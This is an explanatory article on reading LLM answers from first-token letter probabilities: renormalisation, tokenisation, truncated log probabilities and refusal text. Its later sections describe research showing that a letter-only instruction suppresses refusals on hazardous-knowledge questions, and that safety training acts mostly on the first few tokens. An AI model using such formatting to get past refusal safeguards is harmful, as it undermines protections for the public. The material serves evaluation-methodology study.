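# Reading a language model's answer from first-token probabilities, and what happens when refusal text outweighs the options

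## What an answer-letter probability is

A language model is a program that continues text. To find out how a model would answer a question, researchers often write the question in multiple-choice form, with a letter in front of each option, and look up the probability the model assigns to each letter as the first piece of text, or token, in its reply. The model doesn't have to write the reply. This method is called first-token scoring or first-token evaluation.

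Reading a model's answer from letter probabilities began with knowledge tests. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions on 57 subjects. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 1,498 opinion-poll questions from the Pew Research Center. They rescaled the letters' probabilities and ignored every other completion.

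Scoring a knowledge test requires only the most probable letter, but an opinion survey has no correct option, so the percentages themselves are the result. Opinion questions can also draw a reply such as "I don't have personal views", which doesn't begin with an answer letter.

### From text to a list of probabilities

A model takes in text as tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on how its developers built it. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds many tens of thousands of them. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), with $x$ for the text so far, $V$ for the vocabulary and $L(y;x)$ for the logit of token $y$, the probability that $y$ comes next is

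$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

Softmax exponentiates every token's score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. These results are the next-token distribution. Softmax gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so "B" has some probability after any text, even a recipe or a line of code. A researcher can therefore always get a probability for "B", whether or not the model was likely to answer the question.

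To write a reply, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. The token can be the most probable one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The software repeats this process for each token in the reply. First-token scoring uses the first distribution directly, without picking a token.

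Model software usually returns log probabilities, meaning the natural logarithm of each probability. A certain token would have a log probability of 0, and everything less certain is negative: a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and one of 0.12 becomes −2.12. Exponentiating gets the probability back. The logarithms are there for the sake of longer strings. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

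$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately, whereas adding their logarithms avoids this problem. When the answer is a single letter encoded as one token, there is only one logarithm, so there is nothing to add.

### Where the reply begins

Each next-token distribution is specific to one position in a text and can change completely if that position shifts by one token. The scored position is where a researcher reads the probabilities of the answer letters. Its location, and what the model is likely to write there, depend on the kind of model.

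A base model is trained on large amounts of text and learns only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

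His other example is the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then moves on to Florida politics and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, writes two sentences about Bush's terms in office. The replies are very different, but both begin with "George" because the unfinished sentence left little room for any other start.

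MMLU's prompts also encourage the model to answer with a letter. They end with the unfinished line "Answer:", and in the few-shot version, which puts up to five solved questions before the new one, a letter is the obvious way to complete it. An instruction-tuned model in ordinary use instead starts a new turn in a conversation, which can begin in many ways.

The chat template is the format that marks those turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like base models, only continue a sequence of tokens. A few special markers make the sequence a conversation. One opens the system's turn, which holds general instructions. Others open and close the user's turn. The last one opens the assistant's turn, and nothing follows it, so the model's next token is the first token of its reply.

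In Hugging Face's software, the `add_generation_prompt` setting adds this last marker, the tokens that indicate the start of the assistant's response. If a researcher leaves it off, the scored position falls at the end of the user's message, where the letters' probabilities may have little to do with how the model would answer. Leaving out the whole template is even riskier. According to *Gemma* (2024), which introduced a family of Google models, unformatted input is outside the training distribution of the instruction-tuned versions and will very likely lead to worse text.

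In *System1-Arena* (2026), for example, a system message instructs the model to reply with only the label of its answer. The user's message then contains a question, such as which date falls 80 days after 18 March 1968, and four dates labelled A to D. The prompt ends where the template opens the assistant's reply, and the researchers read the log probabilities of the four letters at that point. For GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, they read them just after the reasoning instead.

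### Option mass and renormalisation

Write $O$ for the set of permitted answers, here the letters. The option mass is their total probability at the scored position:

$$M = \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid x)$$

The off-option mass is $1 - M$, whatever text it belongs to. Renormalisation divides each letter's probability by the option mass, so that the letters alone add up to one:

$$q(o) = \frac{P(o \mid x)}{M}$$

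Suppose a researcher asks an instruction-tuned model an opinion question with three options, and the first token of the reply has the following distribution.

| First token | Probability | Log probability | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.62 | −0.48 | left out |
| As | 0.14 | −1.97 | left out |
| A | 0.03 | −3.51 | 15% |
| B | 0.12 | −2.12 | 60% |
| C | 0.05 | −3.00 | 25% |
| everything else | 0.04 | | left out |

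The option mass is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.20. Dividing each option's probability by it gives 15%, 60% and 25%, which go into the results. Suppose also that "I" nearly always begins "I don't have personal opinions" and "As" begins "As an AI". The results then show "60% B" for a model that will probably not choose. Out of a hundred replies drawn at random, about 76 would decline and about 12 would start with B. If the software always picked the most probable token, no reply would start with an answer letter.

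The figure of 60% is correct as a conditional statement: *if* the reply begins with one of the three letters, that letter is B six times in ten. The trouble starts when the condition drops out of the write-up, and nothing in the renormalised figures would remind anyone of it. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of $q$ makes the reason plain. The sum over the whole vocabulary appears both above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

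$$q(B) = \frac{\exp L(B;x)}{\exp L(A;x) + \exp L(B;x) + \exp L(C;x)}$$

The logit of "I" no longer affects the result. Even if it rose until the three letters together had only one millionth of the total probability, the result would still be 15%, 60% and 25%. A second model that always answers with a letter, with probabilities of 0.15 on A, 0.60 on B and 0.25 on C, would get the same three figures.

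Researchers have known for some time that probability can lie outside the options, but they first worried about synonyms rather than refusals. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) defined the option mass, under the name "probability mass on answer choices", because synonyms might hold some of the missing probability. If the listed answer is "whirlpool bath" and the model puts some probability on "bathtub", then part of the missing probability belongs to the same answer in other words. In a starker example from Hugging Face's account of the MMLU code, the model scores a point because it ranks the correct letter highest of the four, although it would have written "Zygote". Hugging Face calls this more of an example than a real use case.

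A low option mass has many possible causes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a renormalised first-token score as one of its two measures of a model's confidence, and lists whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of a chain of reasoning among the things this score removes. A model may also begin with "Sure" and then answer. A first token of "I" is weak evidence of a refusal by itself, since "I would choose B" also starts with it. In the invented example, the off-option mass is 0.80 and the probability on declining text is about 0.76, but the 0.76 can't be calculated from the first-token distribution alone and depends on the stipulation about how the replies continue.

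### Kinds of declining text

Declining text is any reply that does not choose an option. The reason for declining affects what a researcher can conclude about the model, so it helps to name each reason separately.

- *Refusal*: the reply declines because the subject is harmful or sensitive. "I'd rather not discuss terrorist attacks."
- *Inability statement*: the reply claims that the model lacks the capacity, the information or any opinion. "As an AI, I don't have worries of my own."
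- *Abstention*: the reply treats the answer as unknown or impossible to determine. "The passage doesn't show which of the two men arrived first."
- *Abstention option*: the researcher lists a choice such as "Don't know" or "Refused" under its own letter, and the model can pick it. "D", where the list contains "D. Refused".

An abstention option is a permitted answer, so its letter counts towards the option mass. A free-text refusal normally starts with an ordinary word, which falls outside that mass. A model can therefore assign almost no probability to "D. Refused" and still be about to refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) observed both kinds of refusal and combined them into one refusal rate. That is reasonable for counting how often a model declines, but it doesn't show how many refusals used the listed option and so could have been detected from the letter probabilities.

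The first token is also a poor guide to why a model didn't choose an option. A refusal ("I can't help with that"), an inability statement ("I don't have opinions") and an abstention ("I don't know") all start with "I".

### Why researchers use the method anyway

One pass through the model gives the exact probability of every letter, so this method takes little compute. Estimating the same probabilities from written replies would take many samples. With 100 replies, the 0.12 on B in the invented example would have a standard error of about three percentage points, and reducing that to a third of a point would take 10,000 replies. Sampling also gives slightly different results each time, while the log probabilities, as Lambert notes, stay the same apart from minor numerical differences.

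*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) defends the shortcut on the grounds that token probabilities may closely approximate how often each answer would appear if someone sent the same query many times. This is true of the first token by construction, provided that the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. But it extends to the answer only if the reply goes on to choose the option that its first token names. Wang and colleagues found that the first token and the final answer often differ in instruction-tuned models.

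The method also avoids parsing, which means working out from a written reply which option it chose. Parsing rules quickly get complicated. The one in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* takes the first character of the first non-empty line if that is a valid letter. Otherwise it searches the lines from the bottom up for a letter standing alone, and if it finds none, it uses the first character, whatever it is. Any such rule can fail on a refusal, because the reply contains no choice. Reading the letters' probabilities always produces an answer, which is convenient but lets refusals go unnoticed.

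Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the full probability distribution, but companies that sell access to their models show less of it or none. In tests for *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning built on fables, GPT-4o returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 returned none. Stanford's HELM project gave up on token probabilities for its MMLU scores because of such limited access and had models write out the letter instead, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). If a letter is missing from the top 20, its probability is small but unknown, so the sum over the visible letters is only a lower bound on the option mass.

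## Setting up the prompt and reading the letters' probabilities

First-token scoring takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes in those lines raise no error. A misplaced space or an incomplete list of tokens still gives plausible percentages. Several of these mistakes also lower the option mass, so a researcher who finds a low option mass should rule out such mistakes before concluding that the model was about to decline.

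### Writing the prompt

In the chat template, the user's message contains the question, the labelled options, and usually an instruction about the form of the reply. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements. Their prompt told the model to start its answer with "yes" or "no". They explain that a model may otherwise open with "I agree" or some reasoning, which makes the answer harder to extract. They also asked each question in a separate chat, because earlier turns can change an answer unexpectedly.

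Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, control the format more tightly. They have models simulate people from 59 countries answering the World Values Survey, an international poll. A system message describes the person. It is followed by three solved examples, all asking "What is 1+1?", and then the survey question, with an instruction to reply with one of the listed options only. The arithmetic examples show the format without hinting at anyone's values. The correct answer has a different letter in each example so that the model doesn't learn to favour one position.

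These prompting techniques are meant to put a letter at the scored position. They also make the prompt less like the way people normally talk to a chatbot, so a high option mass under these conditions doesn't show that the model would choose an option if someone simply asked.

The order of the options also matters, because models can favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Santurkar and colleagues kept the pollsters' order because answers running from "A great deal" to "Not at all" form a scale. They then repeated their analysis with the options shuffled.

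### Collecting the option tokens

The code that Nguyen and colleagues published runs the model once on the formatted prompt, takes the logits at the last position and applies softmax. The researcher then has to decide which tokens count as which answer.

One answer can have many tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front can all be separate entries in the vocabulary, and the model may use any of them. For DBRX, a model with 132 billion parameters, the code lists 16 tokens that count as "yes" and 30 that count as "no". It adds up the probabilities within each group:

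$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{yes}}} P(t \mid x)$$

Log probabilities must be converted to probabilities before they are summed. If the software returns log probabilities of −0.92 for "Yes" and −2.30 for "yes", exponentiating gives 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50. Adding the logarithms first and then exponentiating would multiply the two probabilities and give 0.04.

The same code also calculates the off-option mass, which it names "other", by subtracting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from one. Nguyen and colleagues discard this figure before they renormalise, although they note that it usually comes from a model avoiding an answer. Anyone who adapts the code can save it without extra computation.

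A list of spellings can also be too generous. "No" is the first token of "No comment" as well.

### The space before the letter

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often attach a space to the word after it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, while a space followed by "D" is token 423. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the usual continuation is token 423, because the tokeniser encodes the space and letter in "Answer: D" as one token. If the prompt already includes the space after the colon, the letter has to follow as token 35.

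In their MMLU tests, Hendrycks and colleagues left the space before the answer letter to the letter's token, whereas Santurkar and colleagues put it in the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared both conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant. The choice also changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter's token. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice benchmark, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

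The effect on calibration is less consistent. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of them that are right. Moving the space into the letter's token reduced this error from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, but left it at about 20 for the instruction-tuned version.

*Mind the Gap* recommends tokenizing the space together with the letter, which suits prompts where the letter comes directly after "Answer:". In a chat, "Answer:" may instead end the user's message, as in the prompts of Jian and colleagues, so the template's markers come between it and the reply. A letter that opens a reply often has no space in front. The safest course is to print the ten most probable tokens at the scored position for a few questions and see which form the model uses. If both forms have noticeable probability, the option's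 probability is their sum. Reading only the wrong form makes the option mass look very low even when the model is answering the question.

### Labels that collide with other text

Labeling the options with letters gives each one a different first token, which full-text options don't always have. In a World Values Survey question about the importance of family, the answers "Not very important" and "Not at all important" both begin with "Not", so the first token can't distinguish them.

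Numbers cause a similar problem on a ten-point scale. If the tokeniser splits "10" into "1" and "0", the probability of "1" as first token covers the answer 1 and the answer 10 together. A second run, with "1" already written into the reply, separates them:

$$P(\text{"10"} \mid x) = P(\text{"1"} \mid x) \times P(\text{"0"} \mid x, \text{"1"})$$

*System1-Arena* labels scale levels from 0 to 9 so that scales with up to ten levels need only one digit per level. Single digits also avoid the problem with spaces, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Its tokeniser splits a space and a "1" into two tokens, and *Mind the Gap* got identical results under both conventions.

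Letter labels can also collide with the first token of a refusal. A list of ten options labelled A to J includes I, which is also the first token of "I don't have personal opinions". The calculation counts such a reply as the ninth option, which raises the option mass when the refusal should lower it. This affects MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, and any ten-point survey item labelled with letters. Leaving I out of the labels solves the problem. The label A is a lesser worry, though it can collide with a reply that begins "A difficult question".

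### From log probabilities to percentages

After summing the probability for each option, the researcher renormalises the sums so that they add up to 1. For poll questions that list "Refused" as an option, Santurkar and colleagues leave its letter out when they calculate the opinion percentages. They calculate a separate refusal probability by dividing the probability of the "Refused" letter by the total for all the letters, including that one.

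Suppose A to D have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and "E. Refused" has 0.05. Dividing each of the first four by their sum, 0.45, gives opinion percentages of 22%, 44%, 22% and 11%. The refusal probability is 0.05 divided by the sum for all five options, 0.50, or 10%. Neither result includes the other half of the first-token distribution. If all of that half led to "I don't have personal views", the model would decline 55% of the time, but the published refusal rate would still be 10%.

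Researchers who study a model's confidence rather than its opinions can define confidence in two ways. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a reliability audit of open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters, uses both. Raw confidence is the probability of the letter the model picks. Normalised confidence is that probability divided by the total probability of the valid letters that the software returned.

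Papers report calibration errors from either definition under the same name. The audit tested all 125 combinations of five instruction-tuned models, five datasets and five prompt wordings. Switching definitions changed the calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.149 on average and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The largest change was for Mistral-7B-Instruct on film-review sentiment, where the error was 0.891 under the raw definition and 0.066 under the normalised one. The model must have been right most of the time while placing very little probability on the label tokens.

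Solved examples in the prompt didn't prevent this. The average shift was largest, at 0.247, for the wording that included three solved examples. Those examples were in the same block of text as the question, whereas Jian and colleagues write theirs as earlier turns of the chat. This may or may not explain the difference.

The audit recommends the normalised definition because it makes papers easier to compare. When refusal text is a concern, it is better to save both the raw and normalised figures, since dividing the raw figure by the normalised one gives the option mass.

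### When the interface returns only the top of the list

When a company's interface returns only the most probable tokens, a letter can be missing from the list. Santurkar and colleagues could get 100 log probabilities from OpenAI and 10 from AI21 Labs. They gave each missing letter $u$ the value

$$\hat p(u) = \min\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} p_i,\ \min_{i \in I} p_i\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of returned tokens. The first term is the probability left over after the returned tokens. The second is the smallest returned probability, which a token outside the list can't exceed. The result is therefore an upper bound on the letter's true probability.

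Jian and colleagues, who request the top 20 tokens, cite that rule but use a different one. With $r$ for the leftover probability, $K$ for the number of missing letters and $V$ for the letters that did appear, each missing letter gets

$$\hat p(u) = \min\Big(\frac{r}{K},\ \min_{v \in V} p_v\Big)$$

Here the cap is the probability of the least likely returned letter, not the least likely returned token. If no letter is returned, every option gets the same probability.

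The choice between these rules hardly matters when the model is answering. It matters a great deal when declining text fills the list. Take three invented cases, each with options A, B and C and a list of 20 tokens:

- The model answers. B has 0.97, the 20 tokens total 0.998, and the smallest is 0.00005.
- Declining text leads, but B is still in the list with 0.06. The tokens total 0.98, and the smallest is 0.001.
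- Declining text takes all 20 places. The tokens total 0.995, and the smallest is 0.0004.

| B's share after renormalisation | Missing letters count as zero | Rule of Santurkar and colleagues | Rule of Jian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 100% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| B is in the list behind declining text | 100% | 96.8% | 75% |
| No letter is in the list | undefined | 33.3% | 33.3% |

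In the second case, B's share can't be 75%. A and C can each have a probability of at most 0.001, so B's true share is at least 96.8%. The rule overestimates A and C because it splits the leftover probability of 0.02 between them, although most of it must belong to other tokens. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that their equal split doesn't bound the true probability of a missing option.

The third case is worse because both rules turn a complete absence of information into an even split between the answers, which can look like a good result. Jian and colleagues measure similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 1 is a perfect match. If 30%, 40% and 30% of real respondents chose the three answers, an even split would score above 0.99, and a model that refused the question would count as an excellent simulator of those people.

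It is hard to judge how often this happened in their study, but their strict format probably made it rare. For four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared the first-token probabilities with 100 sampled replies per prompt and found an average similarity of 0.980. That check compares answer choices, so it is better evidence of the split among the options than of how often a model declined.

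It is more careful to keep bounds on the option mass than to estimate the missing probabilities with a single number. The option mass lies between the sum of the visible letters' probabilities and that sum plus the smaller of $r$ and $K \times \min_{i \in I} p_i$. This gives 0.060 to 0.062 in the second case and 0 to 0.0012 in the third. So a truncated list can show quite precisely that the options hold almost no probability, even when it can't show how that probability is divided among them. For the third case, it is sensible to record a missing value with the option mass beside it.

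Even long lists miss letters. The reliability audit requested 200 tokens, and the share of examples for which every valid letter came back was:

| Dataset | Task | All letters in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 99.3% |
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 98.0% |
| AG News | topic of a news item | 89.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 84.0% |
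| MMLU-Pro | knowledge questions with ten options | 78.6% |

The missing letters had negligible probability compared with the visible ones, so truncation barely affected the audit's normalised figures. But the audit used classification and knowledge tasks, which give a model little reason to decline. Truncating the list to 20 tokens is much more likely to distort the figures for opinion questions, where refusal text can displace the letters.

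### Which interfaces return log probabilities

Some companies have narrowed access to log probabilities. According to an article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, written after the release of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, Google returns log probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. Access can also differ between models from the same company, as the *MORABLES* tests of the older GPT-4o show, so a researcher should check the model's current documentation before designing a study that relies on log probabilities.

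Without the letters' probabilities, Nguyen and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and counted the answers. They asked it 23 times for Claude 3 and Mistral-Large and 50 times for Gemini Pro 1.0. If an answer's true rate is 50%, an estimate from 23 replies has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

*System1-Arena* describes a newer kind of interface, the OpenAI Decisions API, which takes a question with its options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The user no longer has to find the tokens for each option. But the probabilities are already renormalised over the options alone, excluding any refusal text, so the user can't recover the option mass from them.

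### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's first token belongs to its reasoning, so the letters' probabilities there mean very little. If the model has a mode without reasoning, the researcher can switch to it and read the probabilities at the usual position, as *System1-Arena* does for most open models. If not, the researcher reads them at the start of the final answer, as with GPT-OSS.

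In the reliability audit, five models averaged 79.6% accuracy on ARC-Challenge under ordinary prompts. A prompt that asked them to think step by step lowered the score to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scoring rule checked for a letter at the start of the reply, where the models had written words such as "Looking" or "Let". The models had mostly reached the right answers. Searching the same replies for phrases like "Final answer: B" raised the score to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and letting the model write only A, B, C or D raised it to 80.8%. That restriction does no harm on science questions, but it would replace a refusal with a letter on an opinion question.

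A reading taken after the reasoning also depends on the particular reasoning that came before it. If $r$ now stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability of option $o$ is

$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(o \mid x, r)$$

A single run gives one term, $P(o \mid x, r)$, for the chain the software sampled. A chain that ends with "so the answer is B" makes B nearly certain, even if half of the other chains would have ended with C or with a decision not to answer. Averaging over many sampled chains gets closer to the left-hand side but loses the speed that made the method attractive. In line with this, *Mind the Gap* reports that step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 63.9% to 70.1% but also raised its calibration error from 0.5 to 3.75 percentage points.

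## Why a refusal can take most of the first token's probability

If the template, the spaces and the list of option tokens are correct, a low option mass suggests that the model is about to write something other than a letter. With an instruction-tuned model, that may be a refusal. Many refusals start with the same word, so their combined probability is concentrated on one first token.

### Two ways to outweigh the options

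In the first section's invented example, "I" had a probability of 0.62 and the three letters had 0.20 between them. Declining text outweighed all the options together. It can also outweigh each option singly while holding less than their total, as in this second invented example:

| First token | Probability | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | left out |
| A | 0.25 | 42% |
| B | 0.20 | 33% |
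| C | 0.15 | 25% |

Even though the option mass is 0.60, every reply starts with "I" under greedy decoding, where the software always writes the most probable token. If the software samples instead, about 60 replies in 100 start with a letter. Two researchers could therefore ask the same model the same question and both report correctly, one using greedy decoding that it never starts with an answer, and the other using sampling that it usually does.

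Whether "I" is the most likely first token also depends on how probability is divided among the options. If A had 0.58 and the other two letters 0.01 each, the option mass would still be 0.60, but a greedy reply would start with A. If ten equally likely options total 0.90, each has only 0.09, so an "I" at 0.10 is more likely than any of them. Greedy refusals are therefore more likely on questions where the model has no clear favourite, and a survey that drops those questions will make the model look more decided than it is.

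Sampling software usually has a temperature setting, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At $T = 2$, the probability of "I" in the table falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 free-form prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. When the greedy reply was a refusal, an average of 91.9% of replies sampled at a temperature of 2 were also refusals. Yet for 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. So a model may still have a fair chance of answering even when its greedy reply is a refusal.

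### Why refusals collect on a few tokens

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits almost any question, but the first word of an answer depends on what someone asked. The probability of refusing is therefore concentrated on very few openings, while the probability of answering is spread over many.

In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token distributions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on the harmful requests, while the most likely token on the harmless ones, "Here", had only 0.26. Refusals can also share the words that follow the first. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I".

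Safety training may explain part of this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the two versions' next-token distributions. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Base models were also likely to continue safely when the researchers started their replies with a phrase such as "I cannot". It seems that much of what the training had to do was raise the probability of that opening, since a base model can already finish the sentence.

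First-token scoring therefore reads the distribution where safety training changed it most. But the comparison covers only harmful requests, and it is an open question whether a reply such as "I don't have personal opinions" arises the same way.

### From an opening to a probability of declining

Since "I" can also open an answer, only part of its probability counts towards declining. Writing $D$ for the event that the reply declines and $t$ for its first token,

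$$P(D \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid x)\, P(D \mid x, t)$$

The first factor comes from the next-token distribution. The second is the share of replies with that opening that go on to decline, and measuring it requires some replies longer than one token.

In the earlier example, "I" has a first-token probability of 0.40. If 95% of the replies that start with "I" decline, and none of those that start with an option letter do, the model declines 38% of the time. If only half of the "I" replies decline, the model declines 20% of the time, and the other half contain answers that the option letters' probabilities don't include. If those answers are all "I would choose B", the written replies choose A 25% of the time, B 40% and C 15%. B is then the most common answer, although first-token scoring picks A.

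Some researchers list whole phrases instead of single tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates a refusal probability by multiplying the token probabilities within each phrase on a fixed list, then adding up the results. A longer phrase leaves less doubt about what follows, but the method has three weaknesses:

- It misses any refusal in other words, so the sum tends to come out too low.
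- If one phrase on the list is the beginning of another, the sum counts some replies twice.
- A phrase can also open an answer. The list includes "No,", which is a perfectly good reply to a yes-or-no survey question.

A list of refusal openings misses more refusals from some models than from others. Howard and colleagues added openings learned for each model to a standard list, but their detector still missed 20.3% of the refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave under greedy decoding, compared with 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the seven models, most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or a refusal in words that weren't on the list, and only 4.3% started as if to comply and declined later.

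Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) report the most useful figures on single tokens in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. Then they sampled ten open-ended replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched each reply for refusal phrases.

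| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens | "I" | "I" or "As" |
| Replies that refused | 3,713 of 36,680 | 375 of 29,344 |
| Refusals that start this way | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Other replies that start this way | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Share of replies with this opening that refuse | about 87% | about 60% |

The last row is calculated from the others and is the second factor in the formula. Qwen's figure is low because it rarely refuses. About 354 of its refusals start with "I" or "As", but so do about 232 (0.8%) of its 28,969 other replies.

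A first token of "I" is stronger evidence of a refusal on questions that the model tends to refuse. If Llama refuses a question 60% of the time and the other percentages hold, about 99% of its replies starting with "I" are refusals. These figures don't apply directly to an opinion question with listed options, where "I would choose" is a natural way to begin. The 99.5% may also be somewhat too high, because the search looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and so was better at finding refusals that start with "I" than refusals worded differently.

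### What an instruction to give only a letter does

Epifantsev and colleagues also gave the models the original multiple-choice versions, with a system message telling them to output only the letter of the correct answer. They counted a refusal whenever the most probable token in the whole vocabulary wasn't A, B, C or D. By that measure the models almost never refused, even on questions they had usually refused in open form. Refusal wasn't linked to a lack of knowledge, since the models answered the questions they usually refused in open form about as accurately as the ones they never refused.

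The multiple-choice version differs from the open one in that it lists options and requires a letter as the answer. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten open-ended replies but answered correctly as multiple choice. Every prompt contained the question, the four labelled options and the cue "Answer:". Some prompts contained only these, some added the statement that this was a multiple-choice question with one correct option, and others added both that statement and an instruction to reply with only the letter.

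Without the letter-only instruction, "I" had an average probability of about 0.5, even though the prompt listed the options. With the instruction, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and that of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. The sentence about multiple choice had little effect by itself, leaving "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. Putting the instruction in the system message rather than the user's message made no clear difference, and three wordings gave similar results.

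Choosing questions that the model had answered correctly under a letter-only prompt could exaggerate the correct letter's probability, but the same pattern appeared on questions that Llama got wrong. Qwen also failed to settle on a letter until the instruction was added, on 40 questions that it had refused at least once.

A letter-only instruction makes the model actually likely to write a letter, whereas renormalisation only hides the probability on "I". On these 154 questions, the model gives the options a high total probability under the instruction but often refuses when the questions are asked in open form, which supports the earlier warning about strict formats.

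Listing the options may also affect refusal, but Epifantsev and colleagues kept the options in place while varying the instruction, so their comparison can't show how much listing them reduces it. Their questions have correct answers and concern hazardous knowledge, and the instruction might have a weaker or stronger effect on opinion questions.

### How the letter gets ahead inside the model

Llama-3.1-8B processes text through 32 layers, and the last one produces the next-token distribution. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate the distribution at earlier layers. This technique trains a small translator for each layer to convert that layer's intermediate state into next-token probabilities.

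On multiple-choice prompts, the correct letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer. On open-ended prompts, the refusal token's probability rose gradually over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen, and it rose further for questions the model usually refused. Under the letter-only prompt, then, the refusal never seems to build up, which argues against the explanation that it builds up as usual and a letter overtakes it at the end.

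A second measurement supports the same conclusion. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it refused and over prompts it didn't, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". They then measured how closely the activations on each WMDP question aligned with this direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 11 of Llama, questions the model usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. In Qwen, all the WMDP scores were close to zero and the groups were small, and the researchers call that result suggestive.

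Both measurements are correlational, so the researchers also intervened on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the letters' logits, either by setting their output to zero or by replacing it with an average. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, while that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

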